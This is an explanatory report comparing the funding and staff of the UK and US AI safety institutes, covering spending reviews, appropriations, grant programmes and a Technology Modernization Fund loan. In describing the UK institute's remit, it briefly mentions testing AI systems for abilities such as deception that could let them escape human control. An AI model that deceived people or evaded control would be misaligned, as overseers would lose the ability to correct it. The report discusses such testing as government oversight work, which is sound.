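# Budgets and staffing of the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, 2023 to 2025

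## What were the two institutes, and how are such bodies funded and staffed?

The UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Both governments announced them in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Until then, the companies that built the strongest models also did most of the testing, and nobody outside could verify the results. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave this as one reason for a state tester in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Another was that tests involving national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

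The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had very different resources, despite their nearly identical names. Comparing those resources requires care because a British allocation and an American appropriation are different kinds of financial commitment, and staff counts can include quite different groups of people.

### Founding and remit

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November DSIT turned it into a permanent institute. The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the new body and continued their safety research and testing. Two other parts of the Taskforce's work, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, stayed in DSIT as policy work. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute,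 has remained inside the department and describes itself as a directorate, meaning a division of the department.

DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to test advanced systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The first tests were to cover four areas: misuse, such as help with cyber-attacks or weapons; harm to society, such as manipulation or bias; the strength of a model's safeguards; and abilities, such as deception, that might let a system escape human control.

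DSIT said the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for decisions about release. Its work depended on access to the companies' models, which no law required them to give. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access earlier in 2023, and DSIT said only that it would seek the same for the institute.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then the institute, wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had just one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state on AI policy. Hogarth was reporting on his own first year, so a low baseline made his progress look better, and he counted researchers in only one department, not the whole government. But he named the researcher, and his count shows clearly that the British had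 to build their testing team almost from nothing.

The United States started with a large existing agency and gave it new duties. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI. Section 4.1 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary of commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. NIST had to extend its existing guidance on AI risk and secure software to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It also had to start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, such as those in biology and cybersecurity. Finally, it had to write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help make testing environments available.

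Two days after the signing, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would establish the US institute through NIST to support this work. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places for researchers to evaluate new risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi, who already worked at NIST, as chief technology officer.

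Under section 4.2 of the order, the commerce secretary had to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, at first those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and the results of their own red-teaming, but they did not have to hand over the model. The US institute, like its British counterpart, needed the developer's consent to run its own tests.

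NIST gives its workforce as about 3,400 scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff, mainly in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. An archived page shows that NIST gave the same figure in January 2017, so it is a long-standing round number, not a census. It also covers staff working on nanotechnology, quantum science and manufacturing as well as AI. The US institute was therefore set up within an established organisation with laboratories, administrators and a reputation, but the figure does not show how many people there could test a frontier model.

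The US institute had no statute of its own either. In June 2026 the House science committee was still advancing a bill to establish the institute in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Both bodies changed their names in 2025. The UK's technology secretary, Kyle (2025), announced in Munich on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would evaluate AI systems in the service of economic and national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*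 (2025). CAISI stayed within NIST and still relied on voluntary agreements. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "UK institute" and "US institute" here refer to each body under all its names.

### How British money reaches the institute

British funding starts with a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets budgets for all government departments, usually for several years at a time. The Institute for Government's *What is a spending review?* explains the order of events. The chancellor of the exchequer writes to the other ministers and invites bids. The Treasury obtains an economic forecast and works out how much the government can spend in total. Departments send in their bids, Treasury teams look for weaknesses in them, and the chancellor's deputy negotiates with each minister over what is left. Each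 department then receives a letter with its settlement.

DSIT then divides the research part of its settlement among programmes, and the UK institute is one of the smaller ones. The department's one-year settlement for April 2025 to March 2026 included £13.9 billion for research and development, of which DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million, just under 0.5%. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £86 billion for public research, from which DSIT received £58.5 billion for the four years from April 2026. In its October 2025 plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £60 million in each of those years.

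A Spending Review is a statement of intent. The government gains legal authority to spend the money only when Parliament votes the funds each year through documents called the Estimates. The Hansard Society's *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review?* (2025) gives the timetable. Before the financial year opens on 1 April, Parliament approves an advance of around 45% of departmental budgets. In late spring or early summer, the government presents the rest, and an Act of Parliament makes it law. A supplementary round near the end of the financial year allows for corrections.

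In practice the vote changes very little. The Institute for Government cites a parliamentary committee that described the House of Commons' power over spending as close to "a constitutional myth". Ministers and Treasury officials therefore decide what the UK institute gets, and once they publish a figure the institute can plan on it with some confidence. They can also add to it between reviews. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute ahead of that month's Budget, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

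### How American money reaches the institute

Congress sets the budgets of US federal agencies. The fiscal year runs from October to September, and the budget process is supposed to begin early in the calendar year, months before the fiscal year opens. The president sends Congress a nonbinding budget request. The House and the Senate then each draft twelve spending bills, and NIST is funded through the one for commerce, justice and science. Committee members add reports on how they want agencies to divide the money. Negotiators from the two chambers agree on a single bill and publish a joint explanatory statement with it, which gives the agreed instructions in more detail than the law itself. Once both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, the agency has an appropriation.

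An organisation and its supporters in Congress can press for funding at several of these points. Only Congress can fund the work that an executive order gives an agency. In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter of 5 January 2024, two Democrats and two Republicans asked the leaders of the relevant subcommittee to include $10 million for the new US institute. They expected NIST to spend it on extra staff, including experts in red-teaming, on testing environments and on research partnerships. By then, the fiscal year was already three months old, and a quarter of the 270 days that the executive order allowed had passed.

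Congress often fails to pass a new appropriation by October. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level and generally forbids them to start new activities. This is inconvenient for established programmes but worse for new ones, whose previous year's level is zero. Until an appropriation named it, the US institute could use only what NIST could spare from its existing funds.

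When Congress did provide money for the institute, it provided "up to" $10 million, which set a limit but no minimum. NIST receives its research money as a large sum in a shared account, and the explanatory statement indicates how much of it may go to particular purposes. NIST could therefore comply by spending $10 million on the institute, or by spending $4 million and using the other $6 million for other work in the same account. To guarantee the institute a minimum, Congress could have written "not less than", as it does for programmes it wishes to protect. People often leave out "up to" when they repeat the figure, which makes the limit sound like a guaranteed amount. For example, the Insights Association told its members in *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* that the law "included $10 million specifically" for the institute.

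### Counting money and people

A budget is what a body may spend or expects to spend. Outturn is the British term for what it actually spent, which is known only after the year closes. The two can differ because, for example, a contract slips or a post stays empty for six months. A young organisation that is still hiring is especially likely to underspend, because it pays no salaries for unfilled posts. DSIT warned readers of its research plans that the figures were a guide and would not necessarily match outturn, since the department intended to move money between years and away from programmes that underspent. The £66 million and the £60 million a year are therefore plans, though considerably firmer than American figures expressed as "up to" an amount.

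Staff numbers can also mislead. Headcount is the number of people on staff. Full-time equivalent (FTE) adds part-time posts together, so four people who each work half the week make a headcount of four and an FTE of two. When an institute borrows a university professor for a day or two a week, as research bodies commonly do, headcount makes its staff look larger than FTE does.

Staff counts can also differ in whom they include. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build and run tests. Other staff handle policy, operations, recruitment or relations with other governments. When Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that the UK institute had "over 30 technical researchers", he was counting only technical staff, so the institute's total was higher. Comparing one institute's total staff with the other's technical staff would produce a meaningless ratio.

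Seconded staff also complicate headcounts, because they work for the institute while another organisation remains their employer. DSIT's founding paper mentioned companies and charities that had offered to second experts. NIST has a similar arrangement on a far larger scale. In addition to its 3,400 employees, it hosts about 2,700 "associates" from universities, industry and other agencies, whom it counts separately. A researcher who tested models at NIST full-time could therefore be missing from the agency's employee total.

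## What did the UK's £100 million pay for, and what followed it?

The £100 million paid for a taskforce, and testing AI models for dangers was only one of its several jobs. Ministers announced the money without dividing it among those jobs, and it is still unclear how much went on safety. The first firm yearly figure for the institute is the £66 million DSIT planned for 2025/26. The plan then dropped to £60 million a year, and in October 2026 the government added £120 million without saying over what period.

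### A taskforce to build and adopt AI

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023 as start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure to build and run these models, and on buying AI for public services.

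The ministers hoped for faster diagnoses in hospitals and more free time for teachers, and they expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They also wanted "sovereign" capability, so that Britain would have a strong position of its own in the technology. They presented safety mostly as a condition for growth. They argued that businesses and the public would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so the Taskforce would work with industry to make the models safe and reliable. The announcement did not mention a state laboratory that would test companies' models before release. It also gave no period for spending the money, which was separate from about £900 million that the government had already set aside for supercomputers.

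The emphasis moved towards safety within months. The government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair in June, and in its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he connected the job with the coming global summit on AI safety. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. But a ministerial statement to Parliament that autumn still described the £100 million as money to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

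Sunak announced the institute on 26 October. A week later Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told the chair of a House of Lords committee that the Taskforce was moving into a more permanent structure. The government separated the jobs only at this point, leaving public-sector uses of AI and British capability with DSIT. Ministers had stressed those two jobs when they announced the £100 million in April, but the founding paper did not state how much of the money remained for that work.

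The institute can have inherited at most £100 million from the start-up fund. It probably inherited less, because the Taskforce had already been running for half a year and the other two jobs also needed money. Calling the £100 million "the institute's budget" is inaccurate because the sum was not annual and was not meant for safety alone.

It is also unclear whether the £100 million paid for the summit at Bletchley Park. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the event cost the department £27.7 million in the 2023/24 financial year. The requester did not ask which budget paid for it, and DSIT did not specify it. If the money came from the £100 million, the two-day summit used more than a quarter of the start-up fund. The summit cost about 42% of what DSIT later planned to give the institute for 2025/26.

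The £100 million was also not all new money. In the memorandum explaining its 2024/25 Estimate to Parliament, DSIT (2024) listed transfers from other government departments in support of the April 2023 announcement. Such transfers move budget between departments without adding to total public spending. The memorandum also lists a £6.5 million increase in contributions to the institute from "several departments", but it doesn't name them or give the total before the increase. The entry does show that the institute's early funding depended partly on other departments, and that money from the April 2023 package was still being paid out in 2024/25.

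### A promise without a number

In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding as an annual amount "for the rest of this decade", provided the institute could show it still needed that level of public money. The funds would come from the government's research and development budget, which ministers expected to reach £20 billion the following year.

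A promise of that length helps a new public body recruit, since people are more willing to leave a good job for one that will still exist in five years. But DSIT published no figure for 2024/25 alongside it, so outsiders could not tell how much the government had promised per year. The condition was also flexible, because the same government would judge whether the institute still needed the money and have to find it. The Conservatives, who made the promise, left office in July 2024, with most of the years it covered still to come.

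DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025) does not list the institute's spending separately. Its spending chart gives each agency and arm's-length body its own entry, but groups the core department's spending by Estimate lines, the broad headings under which Parliament votes the money. Because the institute is a directorate of the core department, its spending is included in a larger total.

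In the 2024/25 Estimate, the departments' contributions to the institute fall under a heading called "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", which also covers digital infrastructure and funding for Northern Ireland. The contributions count as capital because DSIT's capital budget includes R&D as well as physical assets. DSIT asked Parliament for £208.1 million of capital under that heading, up from £144.0 million. Most of the increase came from internal transfers related to broadband. The total therefore shows only that the institute's capital funding under that heading was less than £208.1 million.

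Some secondary sources give a round figure for the institute's annual budget. The Longterm Wiki, for example, puts it at "approximately 50 million GBP". This is unconfirmed, because the founding paper gives no annual sum and the institute's entry in the 2024/25 Estimate gives only a change in funding. The figure may well come from dividing £100 million equally between the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25. That calculation would assume that the institute got all of the £100 million, that the money ran for exactly two years and that the Taskforce spent it evenly. The first assumption is doubtful for the reasons above. The third is unlikely, because a body that starts with almost no researchers usually spends much less in its first year than in its second.

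£50 million is still a believable budget for 2024/25, given that DSIT planned £66 million for the year after. The budget would then have grown by about a third in one year, which fits an institute that was still hiring. But growth would have been 65% if the 2024/25 budget was £40 million, and 10% if it was £60 million. Only an official figure for the year could show which is right.

The same gap makes it impossible to tell whether the government has kept its promise. If the Taskforce's funding for 2024/25 was £50 million, the government would keep its promise by spending £60 million a year to 2029/30, both in cash and after inflation of 2% a year, which would raise £50 million to about £55 million by the end of the decade. The government would break its promise under the later plan if the 2024/25 funding was above £60 million.

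### From £66 million to £60 million a year

Ministers settled the institute's funding for the rest of the decade in the Spending Review of June 2025. They announced it as part of a larger package for AI growth, much as in April 2023. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, DSIT received £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for AI infrastructure, skills and adoption. The institute's share for testing AI was £240 million, or 12%. The package also included up to £500 million, roughly twice as much, for a new Sovereign AI Unit to build up British AI capability, one of the jobs that the Taskforce had left behind in DSIT.

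DSIT's October 2025 plans divide the £240 million into £60 million for each of the four years from April 2026. That is £6 million, or 9.1%, less in cash than the £66 million for 2025/26. The cut in real terms is larger because prices rise while the allocation stays the same. The value of £60 million in 2025/26 prices is £60 million divided by (1 + *i*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *i* is the yearly rate of inflation and *n* is the number of years since 2025/26. The table gives this value for inflation of 2%, the Bank of England's target, and for 3%.

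| Financial year | Planned cash | In 2025/26 prices, at 2% inflation | In 2025/26 prices, at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.3m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | £56.6m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | £54.9m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | £53.3m |

The institute's 2029/30 budget would buy 16% less than its 2025/26 budget at 2% inflation, and 19% less at 3%. At 2% inflation, the institute would have about £36 million less over the four years than if DSIT had held its budget at £66 million in real terms. These figures may understate the loss, because the institute competes for researchers with AI companies, where pay can rise much faster than general prices.

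In a footnote to the plans, DSIT wrote that the funding "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations", but it did not explain how the institute would maintain them on a falling budget. The £66 million may have included one-off costs, such as setting up equipment, or DSIT may have expected the institute to find savings. The footnote may also mean only that DSIT did not plan for growth. On any of these readings, the government had decided by late 2025 that the institute was about big enough.

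A general shortage of money does not explain the cut to the institute's budget well. DSIT planned to increase its total R&D budget in real terms over the same period, and saving £6 million a year on the institute would make almost no difference to a department with billions to spend on research. Of the nine programmes in DSIT's table, only the institute and the British contribution to European Union programmes were to get less in 2026/27 than in 2025/26. DSIT gave technical reasons for the EU figure, including the end of a temporary guarantee scheme for researchers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which also funds research, was to go from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30.

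DSIT could still change its spending plans, since it also intended to put more money into programmes that produced results. In late 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year", although DSIT's plan for that year was £60 million. The institute had probably not updated the text, since it also still described itself as part of DSIT, which the government had by then decided to abolish. Alternatively, DSIT may have restored the £6 million without announcing it.

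### A new owner and another £120 million

In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham disbanded DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. The minister, Ruth Anderson, replied that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

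The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but took it away from the department that had promised it £240 million over four years, and that department no longer existed. Anderson confirmed that the £9.22 billion budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, would continue. Computer Weekly does not report a similar assurance about the institute's £60 million. A four-year allocation normally follows a team to its new department, so the money was perhaps more likely to be delayed than lost.

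The October 2026 Budget largely removed that worry. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute" for testing, research and technical standards. After the Budget speech, ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) listed the same sum in a package of more than £600 million for AI. The additional £120 million is half of the £240 million settlement.

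The Treasury did not state how many years the £120 million would cover. It specified three years for another item in the same package, £23 million for an institute on the economics of AI. If the government also spreads the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. At 2% inflation, that would still be worth about 40% more in 2029/30 than the £66 million of 2025/26. Spread over five years, the £120 million would add £24 million a year. In both cases it more than makes up for the planned cut, and the idea that the institute needed only to maintain its operations was dropped after about a year.

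The package also contained £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The initiative overlaps with the institute's interest in biological weapons, but the Treasury listed it as a separate investment, so it doesn't belong in the institute's total.

### How much did the institute pass on as grants?

The institute funds grant programmes for outside researchers as well as its own staff and tests. The government has announced these programmes with large round sums that are easy to mistake for additional budget.

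The first was the Systemic Safety Grants, for research on how to keep AI safe and trustworthy as it spreads through the economy. The government announced £8.5 million for them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes a first phase of £4 million, for around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, with the remaining £4.5 million to follow in later phases. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the institute launched the programme in partnership with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI. The article does not break down the £8.5 million by partner.

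After the institute was renamed in 2025, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security and safety, such as preventing misuse or protecting critical systems from failure. The UK government again limited each project to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 projects at that limit, or more if some asked for less.

The Alignment Project, also from 2025, is the largest of the three. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably behave as people intend. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) gives a total of over £15 million, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million for researchers at universities, start-ups and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. The subjects range from cryptography to cognitive science. The institute says it can "mobilize" this money, but it is only one of a coalition of funders providing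 it. Successful applicants can also get cloud computing credits and venture capital investment, neither of which comes from the institute's budget.

The three programmes add up to about £28.5 million. The institute has committed at most that much through them, because its partners pay some of the money, and it may have spent less so far, because recipients draw on a grant over the life of a project. Even if the institute paid the full amount itself within three years, that would be £9.5 million a year, or about 14% of its £66 million budget for 2025/26, leaving most of the budget for its own work. The institute is mainly a research and testing organisation that also gives grants. Adding the grant programmes to its budget would count some of the money twice.

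### Did the UK spend more than any other country?

British ministers often presented the £100 million as a world record. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that, with this initial investment, the UK was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". At a House of Commons committee that autumn, a member asked Donelan whether the government would bring in a law on AI. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she said that it would not do so in that session, and that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety". So she was offering the money partly as an answer to people who wanted legislation.

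The claim is plausible if the comparison is limited to government bodies set up specifically to study the safety of advanced AI. Hardly any others existed in November 2023. The US institute, the UK institute's nearest counterpart, had no appropriation, and two months later four senators were still asking for $10 million for it. Even if the UK spent only a fifth of the £100 million on safety over two years, that would be £10 million a year, which was more than $10 million.

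The claim is much weaker if it covers all funding for AI safety. DSIT published no figures for the other countries in its comparison. Its founding paper also defines AI safety broadly, as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", including accidental, psychological and economic harms. Much other research counts under that definition. Governments fund work on reliable and secure AI through universities, science agencies and defence budgets, which may not list it separately. A fair comparison would have to count such work in every country. It would also have to leave out the part of the £100 million that ministers had announced for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services.

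In November 2023 the Taskforce was about half a year old, and DSIT was also counting the whole of a fund that it had only begun to spend. The evidence shows at most that Britain had made the largest public commitment to a dedicated government body for AI safety, which was significant but narrower than what ministers claimed.

In July 2026, in DSIT's last annual report before its abolition (DSIT, 2026), permanent secretary Emran Mian called the institute "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security. He cited the number of models the institute had tested and the size of its technical staff, but did not mention its budget.

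## Where did the US institute's money come from?

Most of the US institute's funding was money that NIST took from its own laboratories. Starting in fiscal 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, but it gave NIST no extra money for this and cut NIST's budget in the first year. The other large sum was a single payment of $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), a government fund that advances money to agencies for technology projects. Agencies are normally expected to repay at least part of it. The Biden administration asked Congress for far more but did not get it.

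### Starting without an appropriation

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024, when NIST was running on a continuing resolution. NIST therefore had to start the institute with the money and staff it already had for AI.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, from March 2024, is the best guide to the amount. It lists the existing programme of AI research, standards and testing at $35.0 million a year and 28 posts. The programme belonged to NIST's laboratories, which draw their money from the Scientific and Technical Research and Services account. The $35 million was about 4% of the laboratories' budget and had to cover all of NIST's work of this kind. The submission gives no separate figure for the institute, so its cost in those first months is unknown.

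In January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to the appropriations subcommittee. They described the $10 million as initial funding for an institute that would build on existing work at NIST. They expected the money to support extra staff, testing environments, a Joint Research Center to develop better ways of evaluating AI systems, and the institute's consortium of companies and outside organisations. They did not divide the sum among these uses.

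The $10 million would not have covered much of the work if NIST had tried to do all of these tasks at once. In the budget submission, a full-time post in the AI programme costs about $173,000 a year in pay and benefits. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 58 people for a year, with nothing left for computing, testing environments or research partners.

### Up to $10 million, from the laboratories

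Congress passed the fiscal 2024 appropriation in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* reported that NIST would receive "up to $10 million" to establish the institute. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called it a strong down payment. Four senators also welcomed the money in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, but they left out "up to" and praised "$10 million in initial funding". Both statements give the impression that Congress had provided new money for the institute and would soon provide more.

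NIST's own budget staff described the arrangement differently. According to their June 2024 slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), NIST was to "reprogram" up to $10 million of its existing laboratory budget, which means moving money from one purpose to another within the same account. Congress had allowed NIST to spend money on the institute, but NIST had to find that money by spending less on something else.

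Congress cut NIST's laboratory budget from $890.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $857.2 million in fiscal 2024. If NIST used the full $10 million for new work at the institute, the rest of the laboratories had $43.3 million less than the year before, a cut of almost 5%. The savings had to come from outside the 16 areas that Szakal said NIST would keep at their 2023 level, in line with the appropriation and its explanatory statements. Those areas ranged from quantum science and cybersecurity to research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete foundations crumble.

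The words "up to" mattered in practice, because any NIST manager who wanted the institute to get the full amount was competing with colleagues whose own programmes would pay for it. Szakal's slides show $10.0 million for the institute, which suggests that NIST intended to give it the full amount, at least in the first year. But this was a plan made with almost four months of the fiscal year left, and NIST may have spent a different amount.

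### The request for $47.7 million

The Biden administration sent Congress its fiscal 2025 request in the same month that the 2024 appropriation passed. The request would have added $47.7 million to NIST's AI programme, raising its budget from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and its staffing from 28 posts to 72.

The 44 new posts were for 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, 4 programme managers and 4 administrative or technical support staff. NIST expected to lose a quarter of the year's work to vacancies while it hired, so it budgeted for 33 full-time equivalents. Their pay and benefits came to $5.7 million, or 12% of the increase. NIST planned to spend another 58% on research and development contracts ($13.5 million) and grants ($14.0 million). The rest was for equipment, communications, utilities and other services. Most of the money would therefore have gone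 to researchers outside the agency, and NIST's own testing team would not have been very large even with the full increase.

NIST promised that with the increase it would evaluate 3 benchmarks using newly developed AI testbeds in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029. Without the increase it would evaluate none. The request was also supposed to pay for the new testbeds, so the figure without the increase was bound to be zero, which makes the comparison less impressive than it looks.

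The submission does not split the $47.7 million between the institute and a broader programme of AI research, standards and testing. In May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House science committee in *Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* that the request included $50.0 million to realise the goals of both the executive order on AI and the institute. She did not explain the difference of $2.3 million. *Department of Commerce*, the Office of Management and Budget's chapter in the president's budget, gives a figure of $65 million, but this was for AI work across the whole Commerce Department. The institute could therefore have received at most about $50 million from the request, and only if NIST's other AI work had got nothing.

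The request had wide support outside government. In April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and more than 80 other organisations asked Senate appropriators for the full $47.7 million. The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, along with the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. These groups disagree about much of AI policy, but they could agree on NIST partly because its standards are voluntary, so a company could support better testing without accepting new obligations.

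### NIST's own finances

NIST's appeals for more money came after its total budget fell 10.3%, from $1,627.3 million in fiscal 2023 to $1,460.0 million in fiscal 2024. The coalition's letter gives the cut as "over 10 percent", while FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* puts it at nearly 12%.

Both figures overstate the effect on NIST's own work, because NIST's total includes earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects. NIST passes this money to outside organisations for research or construction and cannot use it for its own laboratories. Without earmarks, the budget fell from $1,232.5 million to $1,157.0 million, a cut of 6.1%. A drop in earmarks accounted for more than half of the fall in the total.

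The table shows NIST's budget with earmarks listed separately. The figures come from Szakal's slides and from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

| Fiscal year | NIST total | Laboratories | Facilities | Manufacturing programmes | Earmarks | Limit for the institute, within the laboratory money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,627.3m | $890.5m | $130.0m | $212.0m | $394.8m | none |
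| 2024 | $1,460.0m | $857.2m | $87.8m | $212.0m | $303.0m | $10m |
| 2025 | $1,156.9m | $857.2m | $87.8m | $212.0m | $0 | $10m |
| 2026 | $1,847.1m | $843.9m | $128.0m | $212.0m | $663.2m | $10m |

The 6.1% cut still affected NIST's staffing. In May 2024, Locascio told the House science committee that the cuts had led to a hiring freeze. According to Axios, she also said that NIST had let go students and postdoctoral researchers who were working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical science and biology. Axios does not report whether the freeze covered the institute. Even if NIST exempted it, the institute was recruiting for an agency visibly short of money, and staff elsewhere in NIST had reason to resent its new posts.

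NIST's facilities budget fell by about a third, a much larger cut than its laboratories took. The buildings were already in poor condition. Locascio testified that leaking roofs had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and that a laboratory in Boulder had to work around power failures and spikes that damaged equipment. She cited an estimate by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, that about 63% of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal standards for building conditions. The maintenance backlog was more than $1 billion in fiscal 2023. An institute that tests software needs fewer special buildings than a radiation laboratory, but it still needs reliable power and networks. Locascio named AI first among the fields for which NIST wanted to modernise its computer networks.

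Locascio told the committee that NIST was on track to meet every deadline in the executive order, but that it would be "very, very tough" to continue without additional funding for the institute. She was defending a budget request, so she had an interest in stressing the difficulty. But her remark about the deadlines made the request look less urgent, which makes her account more credible. It also suggests that NIST was meeting the order's demands by moving people and money from other work, and that she doubted it could do so for long.

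### The advance from the Technology Modernization Fund

In July 2024, the institute received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace or improve their information technology. The General Services Administration, which handles government property and purchasing, runs the fund. An independent board of government technology officials picks the projects, so NIST could get the money without waiting for Congress to pass another appropriation.

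The fund's purpose influenced how the government presented the project. According to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), federal agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them. The institute would become a central resource for these agencies, creating evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, issuing guidance on safety and risk management, and doing technical research. GSA expected the investment to save the government "billions of dollars", but its announcement contains no calculation to support this.

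These tasks overlapped almost completely with what the institute was already supposed to do. Locascio said that the money would build the institute's foundation and speed up the development of its testing. The project was formally about helping agencies adopt AI, but the institute could use the money for much of its core work. The fund later renamed the project, as the government had renamed the institute. It was listed as "Improving AI Safety for a Smarter Future" in data from June 2025, and the fund's own page now has "AI evaluations" in place of "AI Safety".

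NIST must repay the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), although the fund may accept less than the full amount. According to *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the law requires any agency that receives TMF money to reimburse the fund on terms set out in a written agreement. In February 2024, five months before NIST's project began, GSA set a minimum repayment of 50% for new investments, with exceptions only if both GSA and the White House budget office approved them. GSA began to favour full repayment in May 2025, but only for new investments, so NIST's terms didn't change. GAO lists NIST's $10 million but doesn't give the repayment rate NIST agreed to.

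The rules in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2024) allow a reasonable estimate of NIST's repayments. An agency whose project would not produce savings for itself could propose to repay 50% or 75% of the money. It normally had to make its first payment within a year of receiving the money and finish repaying within five years, in roughly equal instalments. NIST's project fits this description, since any savings would go to the other agencies that used its tests. Over five years, NIST would owe $1 million a year ($5 million in total) if it repaid 50%, $1.5 million a year if it repaid 75%, and $2 million a year if it repaid in full.

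An agency also has to show that it can repay from its existing resources, without planning to ask Congress for a larger budget. NIST can use any of its accounts that support information technology, so the institute need not repay the money itself. Unless GSA and the budget office granted an exception, the fund added at most about $5 million to what NIST could spend in the long run, and the rest was an interest-free loan. Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of the House science committee, made the money sound more generous than it was when she called it a "one-time grant" in comments to FedScoop.

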